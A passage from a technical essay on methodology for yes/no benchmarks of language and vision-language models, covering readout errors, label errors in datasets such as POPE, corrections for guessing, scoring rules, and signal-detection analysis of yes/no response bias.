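The eight-token rule gives 2,348/2,856, or 82.21%, and the two-token rule gives 2,876/3,780, or 76.08%.

The two-token rule read every "Yes" correctly, but it read 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as yes, which accounts for the whole difference in scores. The object was absent in 660 of these cases, so the rule marked a correct answer wrong, and present in the other 264, so it marked a wrong answer correct. Accuracy fell by 13 points, about twice as much as F1, because F1 doesn't count correct "No" answers.

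The rule turned a "No" into a yes 81% of the time when the object was present and 50% of the time when it was absent, so the scores of the two unused tokens probably reflect which answer the model leaned towards. The resulting score therefore looks plausible, which makes the fault hard to notice. F1 also fell on the other two versions of POPE, from 84.98 to 79.61 on the popular one and from 87.13 to 83.97 on the random one.

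### The same rules on other models

Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the test on four more models and added two readouts. One looks up the yes and no tokens in each model's own vocabulary, and the other parses the written text. These are the F1 scores on the adversarial version:

| Model | Two fixed tokens | Eight fixed tokens | Model's own tokens | Text parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.08 | 82.21 | 82.21 | 82.21 |
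| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.67 | 0.00 | 85.21 | 85.21 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 70.74 | 81.83 | 81.83 | 66.67 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 77.54 | 80.01 | 80.01 | 80.01 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.74 | 0.00 | 84.57 | 84.57 |

On a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, a model that always answers yes has an F1 of 66.67, and one that always answers no has an F1 of zero. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL have different vocabularies from LLaVA-1.5, so the same token IDs stand for different tokens. When graded with two of LLaVA-1.5's token IDs, both models appear to answer yes to almost every question, and with eight they appear to answer no to every question, although their actual F1 scores are about 85.

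Text parsing failed on InstructBLIP, where comparing tokens worked. The text that the researchers' program decoded didn't begin with the answer, so the parser took the first "yes" or "no" from the wrong place. Parsing scored 66.67 on all three versions of POPE, while comparing tokens scored 81.83 to 88.15. Jayakumar and Thilak prove that the two methods agree, except in some ties, if the parser reads only the first token and that token is a listed form of yes or no. In a second run of LLaVA-1.5, the best yes score and the best no score tied on 8 of 3,000 questions.

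These models are small, older, and far behind current ones, and the reference run used a copy of LLaVA-1.5 with its weights rounded to four bits. The effect might be larger or smaller at full precision. There is also no proof that any published paper used the faulty rule. Jayakumar and Thilak examined six papers that report improvements to LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version. Five of them report gains smaller than the 6.13-point difference between the two rules, but none states its readout. The papers' starting scores for the model range from 73.54 to 82.07, which could be due to differences in readout, prompts, or precision.

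The leading space also affects multiple-choice tests. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares treating the space before the answer letter as part of the prompt with treating it as part of the letter's token. On MMLU, changing only this switched first place between Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B. The study covers only models with public weights, because companies that sell access to their models don't provide all the scores the method needs.

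Models that reason before answering pose a further problem because their first token may be unrelated to the answer. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) asked 11 fairly recent models whether faces expressed particular emotions, and checked the total probability each model gave to all forms of yes and no as its first token. For three reasoning models, the total was less than one in three million, so comparing yes with no would have meant comparing words the models had almost no chance of starting with. When the researchers began each answer with "Answer:", the total rose to about 80% or more. But this check doesn't catch every problem. Gemma-3-4b passed it easily without the added word, yet adding the word still considerably improved the model's agreement with human experts.

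### Whether the answer key is right

An error in the answer key is harder to fix than an error in how the model's answer is read, because someone has to review the questions again instead of changing a line of code.

Conversion can create faults that the original question didn't have. As with the "best describes" questions, a distractor may be partly true on its own even though another option is better. Molfese and colleagues print a question about what a desert environment is, with the options "dry and grass covered", "lush and tropical", "arid and parched" and "dry, damp, and lush". The third is clearly the best. After per-option conversion, the answer key has "no" for whether a desert is dry and grass covered. But deserts are dry, and some have grass, so a model could reasonably answer "yes".

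Other statements are true only at certain times. TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, asks whether more than 20% of Americans have passports but doesn't give a year. Of 256 TruthfulQA questions, 19 (7.4%) have an ambiguous time frame, and the answers to about 15 of those could plausibly change. *TruthfulQA* (2021) estimates that people would disagree with 2–6% of its judgments, and warns that this could account for very small differences between models.

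Many of the labels POPE took from MSCOCO are unreliable. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 pictures and agree on every label. Of the questions labelled yes, 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled no. Overall, about one question in seven has a wrong or debatable answer. The wrong yeses mostly involve similar objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and the wrong noes involve things that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass. Many ambiguous cases depend on the meaning of a word, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

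Harder questions had less reliable labels. Among the questions labeled "no", the label was wrong or ambiguous for 9.5% of the adversarial ones, compared with 1.6% of the random ones. The adversarial questions ask about objects that usually appear in similar scenes, so the object is more likely to be somewhere in the picture.

These faults change which models rank highest. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models on average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model says yes less often, which had lowered its score under the original labels. The number of times it answered "no" about an object labelled as present fell from 254 to 78.

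Two other studies found faults in text-only yes/no datasets. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had two experts review those where a group of language models disagreed with the label. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Both methods miss errors in the answer key that the models also make. The first four rows of the table come from Nahum and colleagues and the last two from Vendrow and colleagues.

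| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Wrong labels | Badly posed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Does a reply in a conversation agree with its source? | 21.2% | Not counted |
| MNBM | Does a summary agree with its source? | 16.9% | Not counted |
| VitaminC | Does the evidence support a claim? | 8.1% | Not counted |
| PAWS | Do two sentences mean the same? | 6.2% | Not counted |
| TabFact | Does a statement fit a table? | 1.5% | 13.5% |
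| Navigate | Do these directions lead back to the start? | 0% | 0% |

Anyone can settle a Navigate question by counting steps, which is probably why its answer key is clean. Questions about photographs are much more open to dispute. Vendrow and colleagues used only the yes/no questions in VQA v2.0, a collection of questions about images, because they expected open questions to be more ambiguous. They still rejected 352 of 600. That number overstates the problem, since they discarded both pictures in a pair if either was unclear, but some of the questions can't be answered. For example, one asks whether a baby has socks on, which the picture doesn't show.

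Naturally occurring yes/no questions can also have disputed answers. For *BoolQ* (2019), a set of yes/no questions about short passages, three of its authors labelled 110 questions and agreed with the existing labels on 90%. Five of the disagreements were annotators' mistakes, and the other six concerned ambiguous or debatable questions. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) had new annotators review a sample from a version of this dataset, and for 6.5% of the questions, most of them reversed the original answer.

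Even experts can disagree about a yes/no answer. Four psychology experts had rated the faces that Hallmen and colleagues used. For the five emotions on which they agreed most, kappa for whether an emotion was present was only 39 on a scale of 0 to 100. A program can therefore mark a model's yes as correct because it matches one expert's answer, even though another expert may well have said no.

### What the question writer has to settle

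Converting a question to yes/no form removes disputes about wording, because the question contains one version of the answer and the model accepts or rejects it. The question writer still has to settle disputes about what is true in advance. If the writer proposes "physical phenomena" as an answer to a science question, then the writer has to decide while writing the key whether that answer is correct, just as a grader of free answers would.

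Settling it there makes the decision the same for every model and lets other people inspect and correct it, as Neuhaus and Hein did. But a yes/no answer leaves no room to clarify what is meant. A model describing a picture in its own words can use the term "teddy bear" and nobody will object, but if the question is whether there is a bear, it has to guess how the annotators used the word. The second premise therefore holds for questions like those in Navigate, if researchers check their readout on each model. For questions like the one about the bear, automatic grading is consistent, but people can still dispute the result.

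## Guessing, scoring rules and the number of questions needed

Even when an answer is correctly marked right, the model may have guessed it. The third premise of the case for conversion is that scoring can remove the effects of guessing. Scoring can correct the average for guessing, but guessing also makes scores more random, and reducing that randomness takes more questions.

### Correcting for guesses

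Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. The chance level, *c*, is the probability that a guess is right. The model gets *k* of the questions right through knowledge and (1 − *k*)*c* through luck, so its expected score is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*.

A model that knows 60% of the answers should score 60% in free response, where a blind guess almost never succeeds. It should score 70% with four options and 80% on yes/no questions, although it knows no more than before. Rearranging the formula recovers the share it knows:

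*k* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

For the yes/no score, this gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6.

Educators have long used the same correction in another form. For questions with *m* options, they take the number of right answers and subtract 1/(*m* − 1) for each wrong one. Dividing the result by the number of questions gives (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) again. With two options, the score is the number right minus the number wrong, so 80 right and 20 wrong gives 60. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace this rule to a 1924 work by Holzinger. Their review found 21 rules for questions with a single answer, including this one. Someone who knows half the answers to a set of two-option questions would average between 0% and 87.5%, depending on the rule.

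Correcting every model's score on a yes/no benchmark for guessing changes the scale of the scores but not the models' ranking. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, which simulated examinations with five-option questions using the same model of guessing. They compared plain marking, Holzinger's rule and a rule that deducts a full point for each wrong answer. When examinees answered every question and the pass mark was adjusted to each rule, the same examinees passed under all three rules. The correction is useful mainly for comparing scores across formats.

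### The cost in extra questions

On *n* independent questions, the share of right answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Subtracting *c* has no effect on the variance, but dividing by 1 − *c* increases it, so the variance of the corrected estimate is

*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *c*)²).

The table applies this to a model that knows 60% of the answers. The last column shows how many questions are needed to estimate that share to within three percentage points with 95% confidence.

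| Format | Chance level | Expected score | Variance × *n* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0% | 60% | 0.24 | about 1,020 |
| Four options | 25% | 70% | 0.37 | about 1,590 |
| Yes/no | 50% | 80% | 0.64 | about 2,730 |

A yes/no test therefore needs about 2.7 times as many questions as a free-response test, and 1.7 times as many as a four-option multiple-choice test. The raw yes/no score is the least variable of the three, but guessing halves the differences between models' scores. If one model knows the answers to ten percentage points more of the questions than another, their yes/no scores differ by only five points.

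The increase in the number of questions needed is largest for weak models. Substituting for *p* shows that a yes/no test needs (1 + *k*)/*k* times as many questions as a free-response test. This ratio is 6 for a model that knows 20% of the answers (*k* = 0.2) and falls towards 2 for one that knows nearly all of them. Compared with a four-option test, the ratio is 3(1 + *k*)/(1 + 3*k*), which falls from 2.25 towards 1.5 over the same range.

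Detecting small differences takes many questions. In the examinations that Pink and colleagues modelled, the pass mark corresponded to knowing half the answers. An exam with five-option questions needed 17 of them to have a 95% chance of correctly failing an examinee who knew 25% of the answers, and 402 for one who knew 45%. With yes/no questions, the same calculation gives more than 800 for the second examinee. Benchmark users often want to compare models with close scores, so the larger numbers are the relevant ones.

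Ranking very different models takes far fewer questions. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected the 41 most informative of 31,554 multiple-choice questions, and more than nine in ten pairs of models stayed in the same order. But these were easy to tell apart, because they ranged from models with 70 million parameters to recent large systems.

### Several questions from one original

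Per-option conversion turns 1,000 four-option questions into 4,000 yes/no questions, but the four questions from each original are not independent. A model that misclassifies heat, light and sound as forms of fuel will probably answer yes to "fuel" and no to "energy", so one confusion produces two errors.

Suppose 1,000 four-option questions are converted into 4,000 yes/no questions, and a model answers yes to exactly one option per original question, picking the right one 70% of the time. It gets all four converted questions right when it picks correctly and two of the four right otherwise, so its accuracy is 85%. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the random error in the score) of 0.56 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.72, so the 4,000 answers give only as much precision as about 2,430 independent ones. If a model always got all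 four right or all four wrong, they would give only as much precision as 1,000 independent answers.

The remedy is to cluster the errors by original question. When every original produces the same number of converted questions, a researcher can average the marks within each original and calculate the standard error from those averages. When the numbers differ, the steps are:

1. Subtract the overall score from the mark for each converted question.
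2. Add up these differences within each original question and square each total.
3. Add the squares, divide by the square of the number of converted questions, and take the square root.

To compare two models, the researcher does the same with the difference between their marks on each question. In POPE, the benchmark about objects in pictures, the six questions in each version share a picture, so the picture is the natural cluster. Pink and colleagues' calculations assume independent answers, so they would understate the number of questions needed for tests like these.

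### Marking the questions as a set

A benchmark builder can also combine the answers to related questions into one mark, and the choice of rule greatly affects the result. When Kanzow and colleagues re-marked old dental examinations using different rules, the average mark on multiple true-false questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.96 out of 1.

Three scoring rules are common for converted questions. Plain accuracy counts every answer equally. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and the accuracy on questions whose answer is no. All-options scoring gives credit only if the model correctly answers every yes/no question made from the same original. The table shows the average scores expected from four ways of answering without any knowledge, for a four-option question converted into one question whose answer is yes and three whose answer is no.

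| Way of answering | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | All-options scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Always yes | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin for each option | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Accept one option at random | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |

Plain accuracy is misleading here because a model can score 75% without reading the question. Balanced accuracy gives all four strategies 50%. Under all-options scoring, a model that always repeats one answer scores zero, and one that flips a coin gets all four options right one time in 16.

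All-options scoring, in the last row, has no single chance level. A model that guesses separately for each option does best by saying yes a quarter of the time, which gets 10.5% of questions right. If it can see or remember that exactly one option is right, it can reach 25%, the same as in ordinary multiple choice.

All-options scoring also recovers much of the precision that yes/no questions lose. If a model knows 60% of the original questions completely and guesses yes or no at random on the rest, its expected score is 62.5%. The variance figure is then 0.27 per original question, close to the 0.24 for free response, though the model must answer four times as many prompts. However, scattered mistakes lower the score sharply. A model that judges 90% of options correctly, with independent errors, gets full credit on only 66% of four-option questions and 43% of eight-option ones.

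Fu and colleagues' *MME* asks two questions about each image, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. It adds the percentage of questions a model answers correctly to the percentage of images for which it answers both correctly, so each part of the benchmark has a maximum score of 200. Random guessing averages 75, from 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second, and a model that always says yes scores 50.

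The paired score can show that a model with the ordinary accuracy of a guesser is not answering at random. PandaGPT, an early model, scored 50% on ordinary accuracy and zero on pairs in the parts on counting, position, colour and reading text. It must have got exactly one question right in every pair, which happens when a model gives the same answer to both.

This also means that correcting a paired score for a 25% chance level can understate how much a model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the pairs and says yes to everything else. Its paired score is 60%, because none of its guesses earns credit, but the correction would reduce that to 47%.

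Scoring questions in pairs also leaves fewer items to count. The arithmetic part of *MME* has 20 images, each with one pair of questions, so a model guessing at random could easily get anywhere from 10% to 40% of the pairs right.

*HallusionBench* groups its yes/no questions in two ways. Some of its pictures are originals, and people have edited others so that the correct answer changes. Guan and colleagues report the share of pictures for which a model gets every question right, and the share of questions that it gets right for every version of the picture. The second measure checks whether the model is really looking at the picture, since repeating one answer will fail when an edit reverses the truth. They also print the results of random answers:

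| | All questions | Every question about a picture | Every picture for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 65.3% | 39.9% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.9% | 24.9% | 10.6% |
| Random answers | 46.0% | 18.2% | 15.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 beats random answers on the first two measures but not on the third. Only two of the 15 models, GPT-4V and Claude 3, beat random answers on all three. The random row is a rough guide, because coin flips should average 50% overall. The groups also vary in size, so their chance level is harder to work out than *MME*'s 25%.

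### Exact scoring of select-all questions

For select-all questions, all-options scoring counts an answer as correct only if the model chooses every correct option and no others. Xu and colleagues used it on *SATA-BENCH*, which has 1,604 such questions on subjects including law, biomedicine and news. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 27 models, at 41.8%, even though on average 87.5% of the options it chose were correct and it chose 81.2% of the correct options.

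These figures are compatible because the questions have about nine options on average. A model that judged 91% of options correctly, with independent errors, would get only 43% of nine-option questions fully right. *SPM-Bench* criticises exact match as "overly strict" because it scores a partly correct answer the same as a completely wrong one. Guessing hardly affects exact-match scores, however, since coin-flipping would solve one nine-option question in 512.

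Much of the difficulty lay in deciding how many options to choose. o3 chose the right number for 46% of questions, and most models chose too few. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many correct answers each question had, the average exact-match score rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. Telling them only the average number for the whole benchmark lowered the score from 33.0% to 27.3%. Exact match therefore tests whether a model can judge how many options are correct, as well as whether it knows which ones are.

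Asking about each option separately can produce the opposite error. When Xu and colleagues did this, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B accepted 89.5% of the correct options, but it also accepted so many wrong ones that it got only 0.1% of the sets exactly right. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

### Penalties and the choice not to answer

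Correcting scores for guessing after the test can't change how a model answers. Under negative marking, the instructions state the penalty in advance and allow the model to abstain. On a question with *m* options, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 1/(*m* − 1) of a point, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

For a yes/no question, the penalty is a full point. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns 2*q* − 1 points on average. This is positive whenever *q* is above one half, so a model with even a slight hint should answer. A larger penalty raises this threshold. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, answering improves the expected score only when *q* exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). One old rule in the review of single-answer scoring deducts three points for a wrong answer to a two-option question, so a model should answer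 only when it is at least 75% sure.

Balepur and colleagues recommend penalizing wrong answers when testing language models. Examiners rarely do this with students, partly because it can cause stress, which is less of a concern with models. Pink and colleagues raise another objection, that penalties reward a willingness to take risks, which is unrelated to knowledge. This objection also applies to models, because some abstain much more readily than others.

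*Check The Scoreboard* (August 2026) compared six alternative scoring schemes with plain accuracy. It tested 31 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC (school science), MMLU and *SuperGPQA* (graduate level). Each prompt explained how the model would be scored. The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models on ARC matched the ranking by plain accuracy, where 1 means an identical order.

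| Scheme | What the model does | Agreement with plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, reworded prompt | Picks one option | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | Picks one option or abstains | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | Picks one option and states low, medium or high confidence | 0.95 |
| Probability scoring | Gives every option a probability | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | 0.86 |
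| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalties | Does the same, but loses points for eliminating the right answer | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the models' ranking no more than rewording the prompt did, which makes sense because the penalty only rescales the score of a model that never abstains. GPT-5 scored 93.8% on MMLU under plain marking. The penalty alone would lower that to 91.7%, and its actual score with negative marking was 92.0%. Command-R+, which abstained more than any other model, fell from 75.1% to 61.8%, whereas the penalty alone would have lowered its score to 66.8%. It probably abstained on questions where its answer would have been better than a guess.

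In confidence-based marking, a right answer earns one point at low confidence, two at medium and three at high. A wrong answer loses nothing at low confidence, two points at medium and six at high. A model's expected score is highest with medium confidence when its chance of being right is between two thirds and 80%, and with high confidence above that. GPT models were the least likely to state low confidence on the hardest benchmark, *SuperGPQA*.

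The schemes that changed the rankings most may have partly measured how well models follow instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% on ARC under plain marking and zero under probability scoring, which suggests that it wasn't giving usable replies. The study also ran each test only once. Its most practical result is that the scheme that lets models answer until correct best predicted which models people prefer on LLM Arena, where users vote on models' replies. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 18th to third on *SuperGPQA* under this scheme.

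Three of the six alternatives provide no extra information on a single yes/no question. A model that learns its "yes" was wrong knows the answer must be no, so the examiner learns nothing from a second attempt. Eliminating "no" is the same as choosing "yes", and elimination with penalties becomes negative marking. Only negative marking, stated confidence and probabilities provide extra information, and the first two hardly changed the ranking.

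### When wrong answers aren't random

The correction assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it can't identify the correct answer. Fei and colleagues provide good evidence against this from 189 models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model in which the probability of choosing option *j* is proportional to e^(*aⱼ*θ + *cⱼ*), where θ is the language model's ability, *cⱼ* is the option's basic appeal and *aⱼ* is how that appeal changes with ability. Further terms account for biases, such as one towards a certain position in the list.

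Which wrong option a model chooses gives information about its ability. When Fei and colleagues estimated ability from wrong answers alone, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the full data, compared with 0.98 when they used only whether each answer was right or wrong. For example, in one ARC question whose answer is the Sun, models with partial knowledge tend to choose Saturn. The study switched off step-by-step reasoning and used first-token probabilities, so wrong answers that follow long reasoning might show a different pattern.

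Partial knowledge makes the corrected score higher than the share of questions a model can answer without guessing. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a four-option test without guessing, and can rule out two wrong options on each of the others. It guesses correctly on half of those, so it scores 80%, or 73% after correction.

False beliefs have the opposite effect. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers, has a false belief that leads to the wrong answer on a share *b*, and guesses the rest, the corrected score is

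*k* − *bc*/(1 − *c*).

With four options the corrected score is *k* − *b*/3, and with yes/no questions it is *k* − *b*. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions (*k*) and is misled on 20% (*b*) would get a corrected score of 53% in multiple choice and 40% on yes/no questions. So the correction can fail to make scores from different formats comparable, which is its main purpose.

When a model has learned a wrong answer, its score depends on which distractors the benchmark uses. In the science example, a model that has learned "fuel" as the answer will wrongly reject "energy" and wrongly accept "fuel", but it will correctly reject "matter" and "electricity", though for the wrong reason. It therefore scores 50% if the benchmark asks about all four options, the same as coin-flipping, and zero if the benchmark asks only about "energy" and "fuel".

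Real models do score below chance. GPT-4V correctly answered 75.6% of the questions about unedited material in *HallusionBench*, but only 37.7% of those about edited pictures. Guan and colleagues found that it recognised famous optical illusions and then answered from memory, even when an edit had changed the picture. Greater knowledge of the originals made these wrong answers more likely.

A very low score can also mean that a model isn't answering. In *MME*, GPT-4V scored 97% on film posters but zero on 340 questions about celebrities, where random guessing would have got about half right. It most likely gave no usable yes or no. The guessing formula would turn that zero into −100%, so when a corrected score is negative, researchers should read the replies before concluding anything about what the model knows.

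## Preferences for answering yes or no

The correction for guessing assumes that when a model guesses, it is equally likely to answer yes or no. Many models instead have an answer bias, which is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the question. The third premise of the case for conversion holds only if scoring removes the effect of this bias too.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A yes/no score depends on both a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones and its tendency to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates the two. It assumes that each question gives the model some evidence for "yes", with more on average when yes is correct, and that the model says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence when yes is correct and the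 average when no is correct. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above or below the midpoint between those averages.

Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is how often the model says yes when yes is correct, and the false-alarm rate, *FA*, is how often it says yes when no is correct. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

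*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A model with a criterion of zero leans towards neither answer, a positive criterion means it leans towards no, and a negative criterion means it leans towards yes. The table compares two models that have the same sensitivity, *d′* = 2, but lean in opposite directions.

| | Leans towards yes (*c* = −0.5) | Leans towards no (*c* = +0.5) |
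|---|---|---|
| Correct when the answer is yes | 93% | 69% |
| Correct when the answer is no | 69% | 93% |
| Accuracy if half the answers are yes | 81% | 81% |
| Accuracy if a quarter are yes | 75% | 87% |
| Accuracy if three quarters are yes | 87% | 75% |

When each option of a four-option question is turned into its own yes/no question, a quarter of the correct answers are yes. The model that leans towards no then scores 12 points higher, although it is no better at telling true from false.

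A model with the same sensitivity and no lean would score 84% on all three keys. Balancing the key gives the two biased models equal scores and stops either from gaining by its bias, but both still score three points below the unbiased model. With a stronger lean, of *c* = 1 or −1, the gap is ten points.

Biased models can score well on real benchmarks. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) asked eight vision-language models 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph have the same colour or material. The two things differ in three quarters of the pairs. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest accuracy, 79.1%, because it judged 97.0% of the differing pairs correctly, though it was right on only 25.6% of the matching pairs. Its balanced accuracy was 61.3%, lower than the 64.0% of InternVL3.5-8B, which is biased towards answering that the two things match.

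Models with opposite biases can also have similar balanced accuracy. Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 65% for gemma-2-9b and 64% for Phi-3.5-mini on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples.

The formulas give no finite *d′* for a model that says yes to every question, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a log-linear correction, which adds half a yes to the count and one to the number of questions before calculating each rate. Twenty yeses out of twenty then become 20.5 out of 21, or 98%. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread for both kinds of question. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which studies models' confidence in their answers, found unequal spreads in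 every model it tested. When the spreads differ, *d′* changes with the threshold, so a small difference in *d′* between two models with different leans may come only from those leans.

### A pull towards "no" in English

People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of what they believe, which researchers call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. Braun asked five models questions from nine tasks on legal texts. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish.

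Braun asked each question in five ways. For a contract clause, the neutral version asks the model to choose between "valid" (option A) and "void" (option B). Of the other four, one asks whether the clause is valid, one asks whether the model agrees that it is valid, one uses "Don't you agree" instead, and one asks whether the model disagrees that it is valid. The table gives the number of replies to the 3,394 English questions.

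| Model | Chose B, neutral | Said "no", plain yes/no | Chose A, neutral | Said "no", "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,915 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,704 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | 2,985 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 1,768 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 2,129 | 1,476 |

Every model rejected the clause more often when the question was yes/no, by between 31% and 203%, which is the opposite of acquiescence. If wording made no difference, the first two columns of numbers would match, because answering "no" to "Is this clause valid?" means the same as choosing "void".

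The results fit a bias against endorsing the suggested answer at least as well as they fit Braun's conclusion that the models are biased towards the word "no" itself, whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Braun's evidence is that four of the five models also said "no" to the "Do you disagree" question more often than they chose B in the neutral version. But "no" to that question means the clause is valid, which corresponds to choosing A. All five models said "no" less often than they chose A, as the last two columns show.

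There was no consistent pattern in the other two languages. Changing from the neutral to the plain yes/no question lowered GPT-4o's count of B answers by 24% in German and raised it by 21% in Polish. With only one task in each language, it's hard to know whether the language or the task caused the difference.

The effect on accuracy depended on which mistakes a model was already making. In a task about confidentiality agreements, Mistral wrongly chose the first option in 48% of cases, so a push towards "no" made it more accurate. In a task about non-compete clauses, Llama-3.3-70B made that mistake in only 2% of cases, and the same push made it less accurate.

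Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, also found that models tend to say "no" when giving moral advice, and suggest that this comes from training them to be chatbots. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and wrote two versions of each question, one about doing something and one about not doing it. According to 404 Media, people's answers to the two versions differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for four models.

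### Models that lean in opposite directions

A wider range of models shows no shared preference for yes or no. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one example, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at a party. The correct answer is yes if the model is then asked whether it is true that Savir might be there, and no if it is asked whether this is *false*. Both answers are reversed for invalid inferences, such as from "might" to "probably". "Yes" is therefore correct for valid inferences when the model is asked whether the conclusion is true, and for invalid ones when it is asked whether the conclusion is false.

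The paper measures this preference as accuracy on yes questions minus accuracy on no questions. By this measure, 15 models leaned towards yes and 14 towards no. The table shows five of these models, and its last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when it is no | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 87% | 1.6 | +0.3 |
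| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 29% | 89% | 0.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% | 0.2 | −1.4 |

Hasan and colleagues score each model by its "competence floor", the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. A model that always says yes has a floor of zero and one that flips a coin has a floor of 50%, whereas balanced accuracy is 50% for both. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of all the questions right, but its floor is 10%.

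Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. The other 20 may still know something about the logic, because a preference for one answer can lower the floor as well as a lack of ability. Granite's floor is 29%, but it said yes 29% of the time when yes was right and 11% of the time when no was right, so it could partly tell the two apart. Opus 4.7 has a lower floor than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more sensitive. The floor helps detect a preference for yes or no, but it is a poor way to rank models by what they know.

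Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better in normal use. Some of the negated questions were also confusing. But excluding all negated questions raised the number of models above 50% only from nine to ten.

A model's preference for yes or no can also change from one version to the next. Dong and colleagues tested two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B on questions about whether to use a tool. One was biased toward no and the other toward yes.

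### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Dong and colleagues also separated a tendency to advise against an action from a tendency to answer "no". Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is a wise choice. Reversed versions ask, for example, whether using it is a mistake, so that "no" means the tool should be used. A model that tends to advise against acting will answer "no" to the first version and "yes" to the second, whereas one that tends to answer "no" will do so for both.

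If *t* is the reluctance to act and *b* is the preference for "no", the ordinary question measures *t* + *b* and the reversed question measures *t* − *b*. Half the sum of the two measurements is *t*, and half their difference is *b*. For four of the 16 models tested, the preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act. The other 12 were still reluctant to act after this preference was subtracted.

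In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas. The trials covered ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differed in the amount of reasoning requested.

When a model answers "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" with "no", it produces a particular word, picks the option printed second, and rejects the suggestion. A preference for any of these would have the same result. Huang separated them by varying three things:

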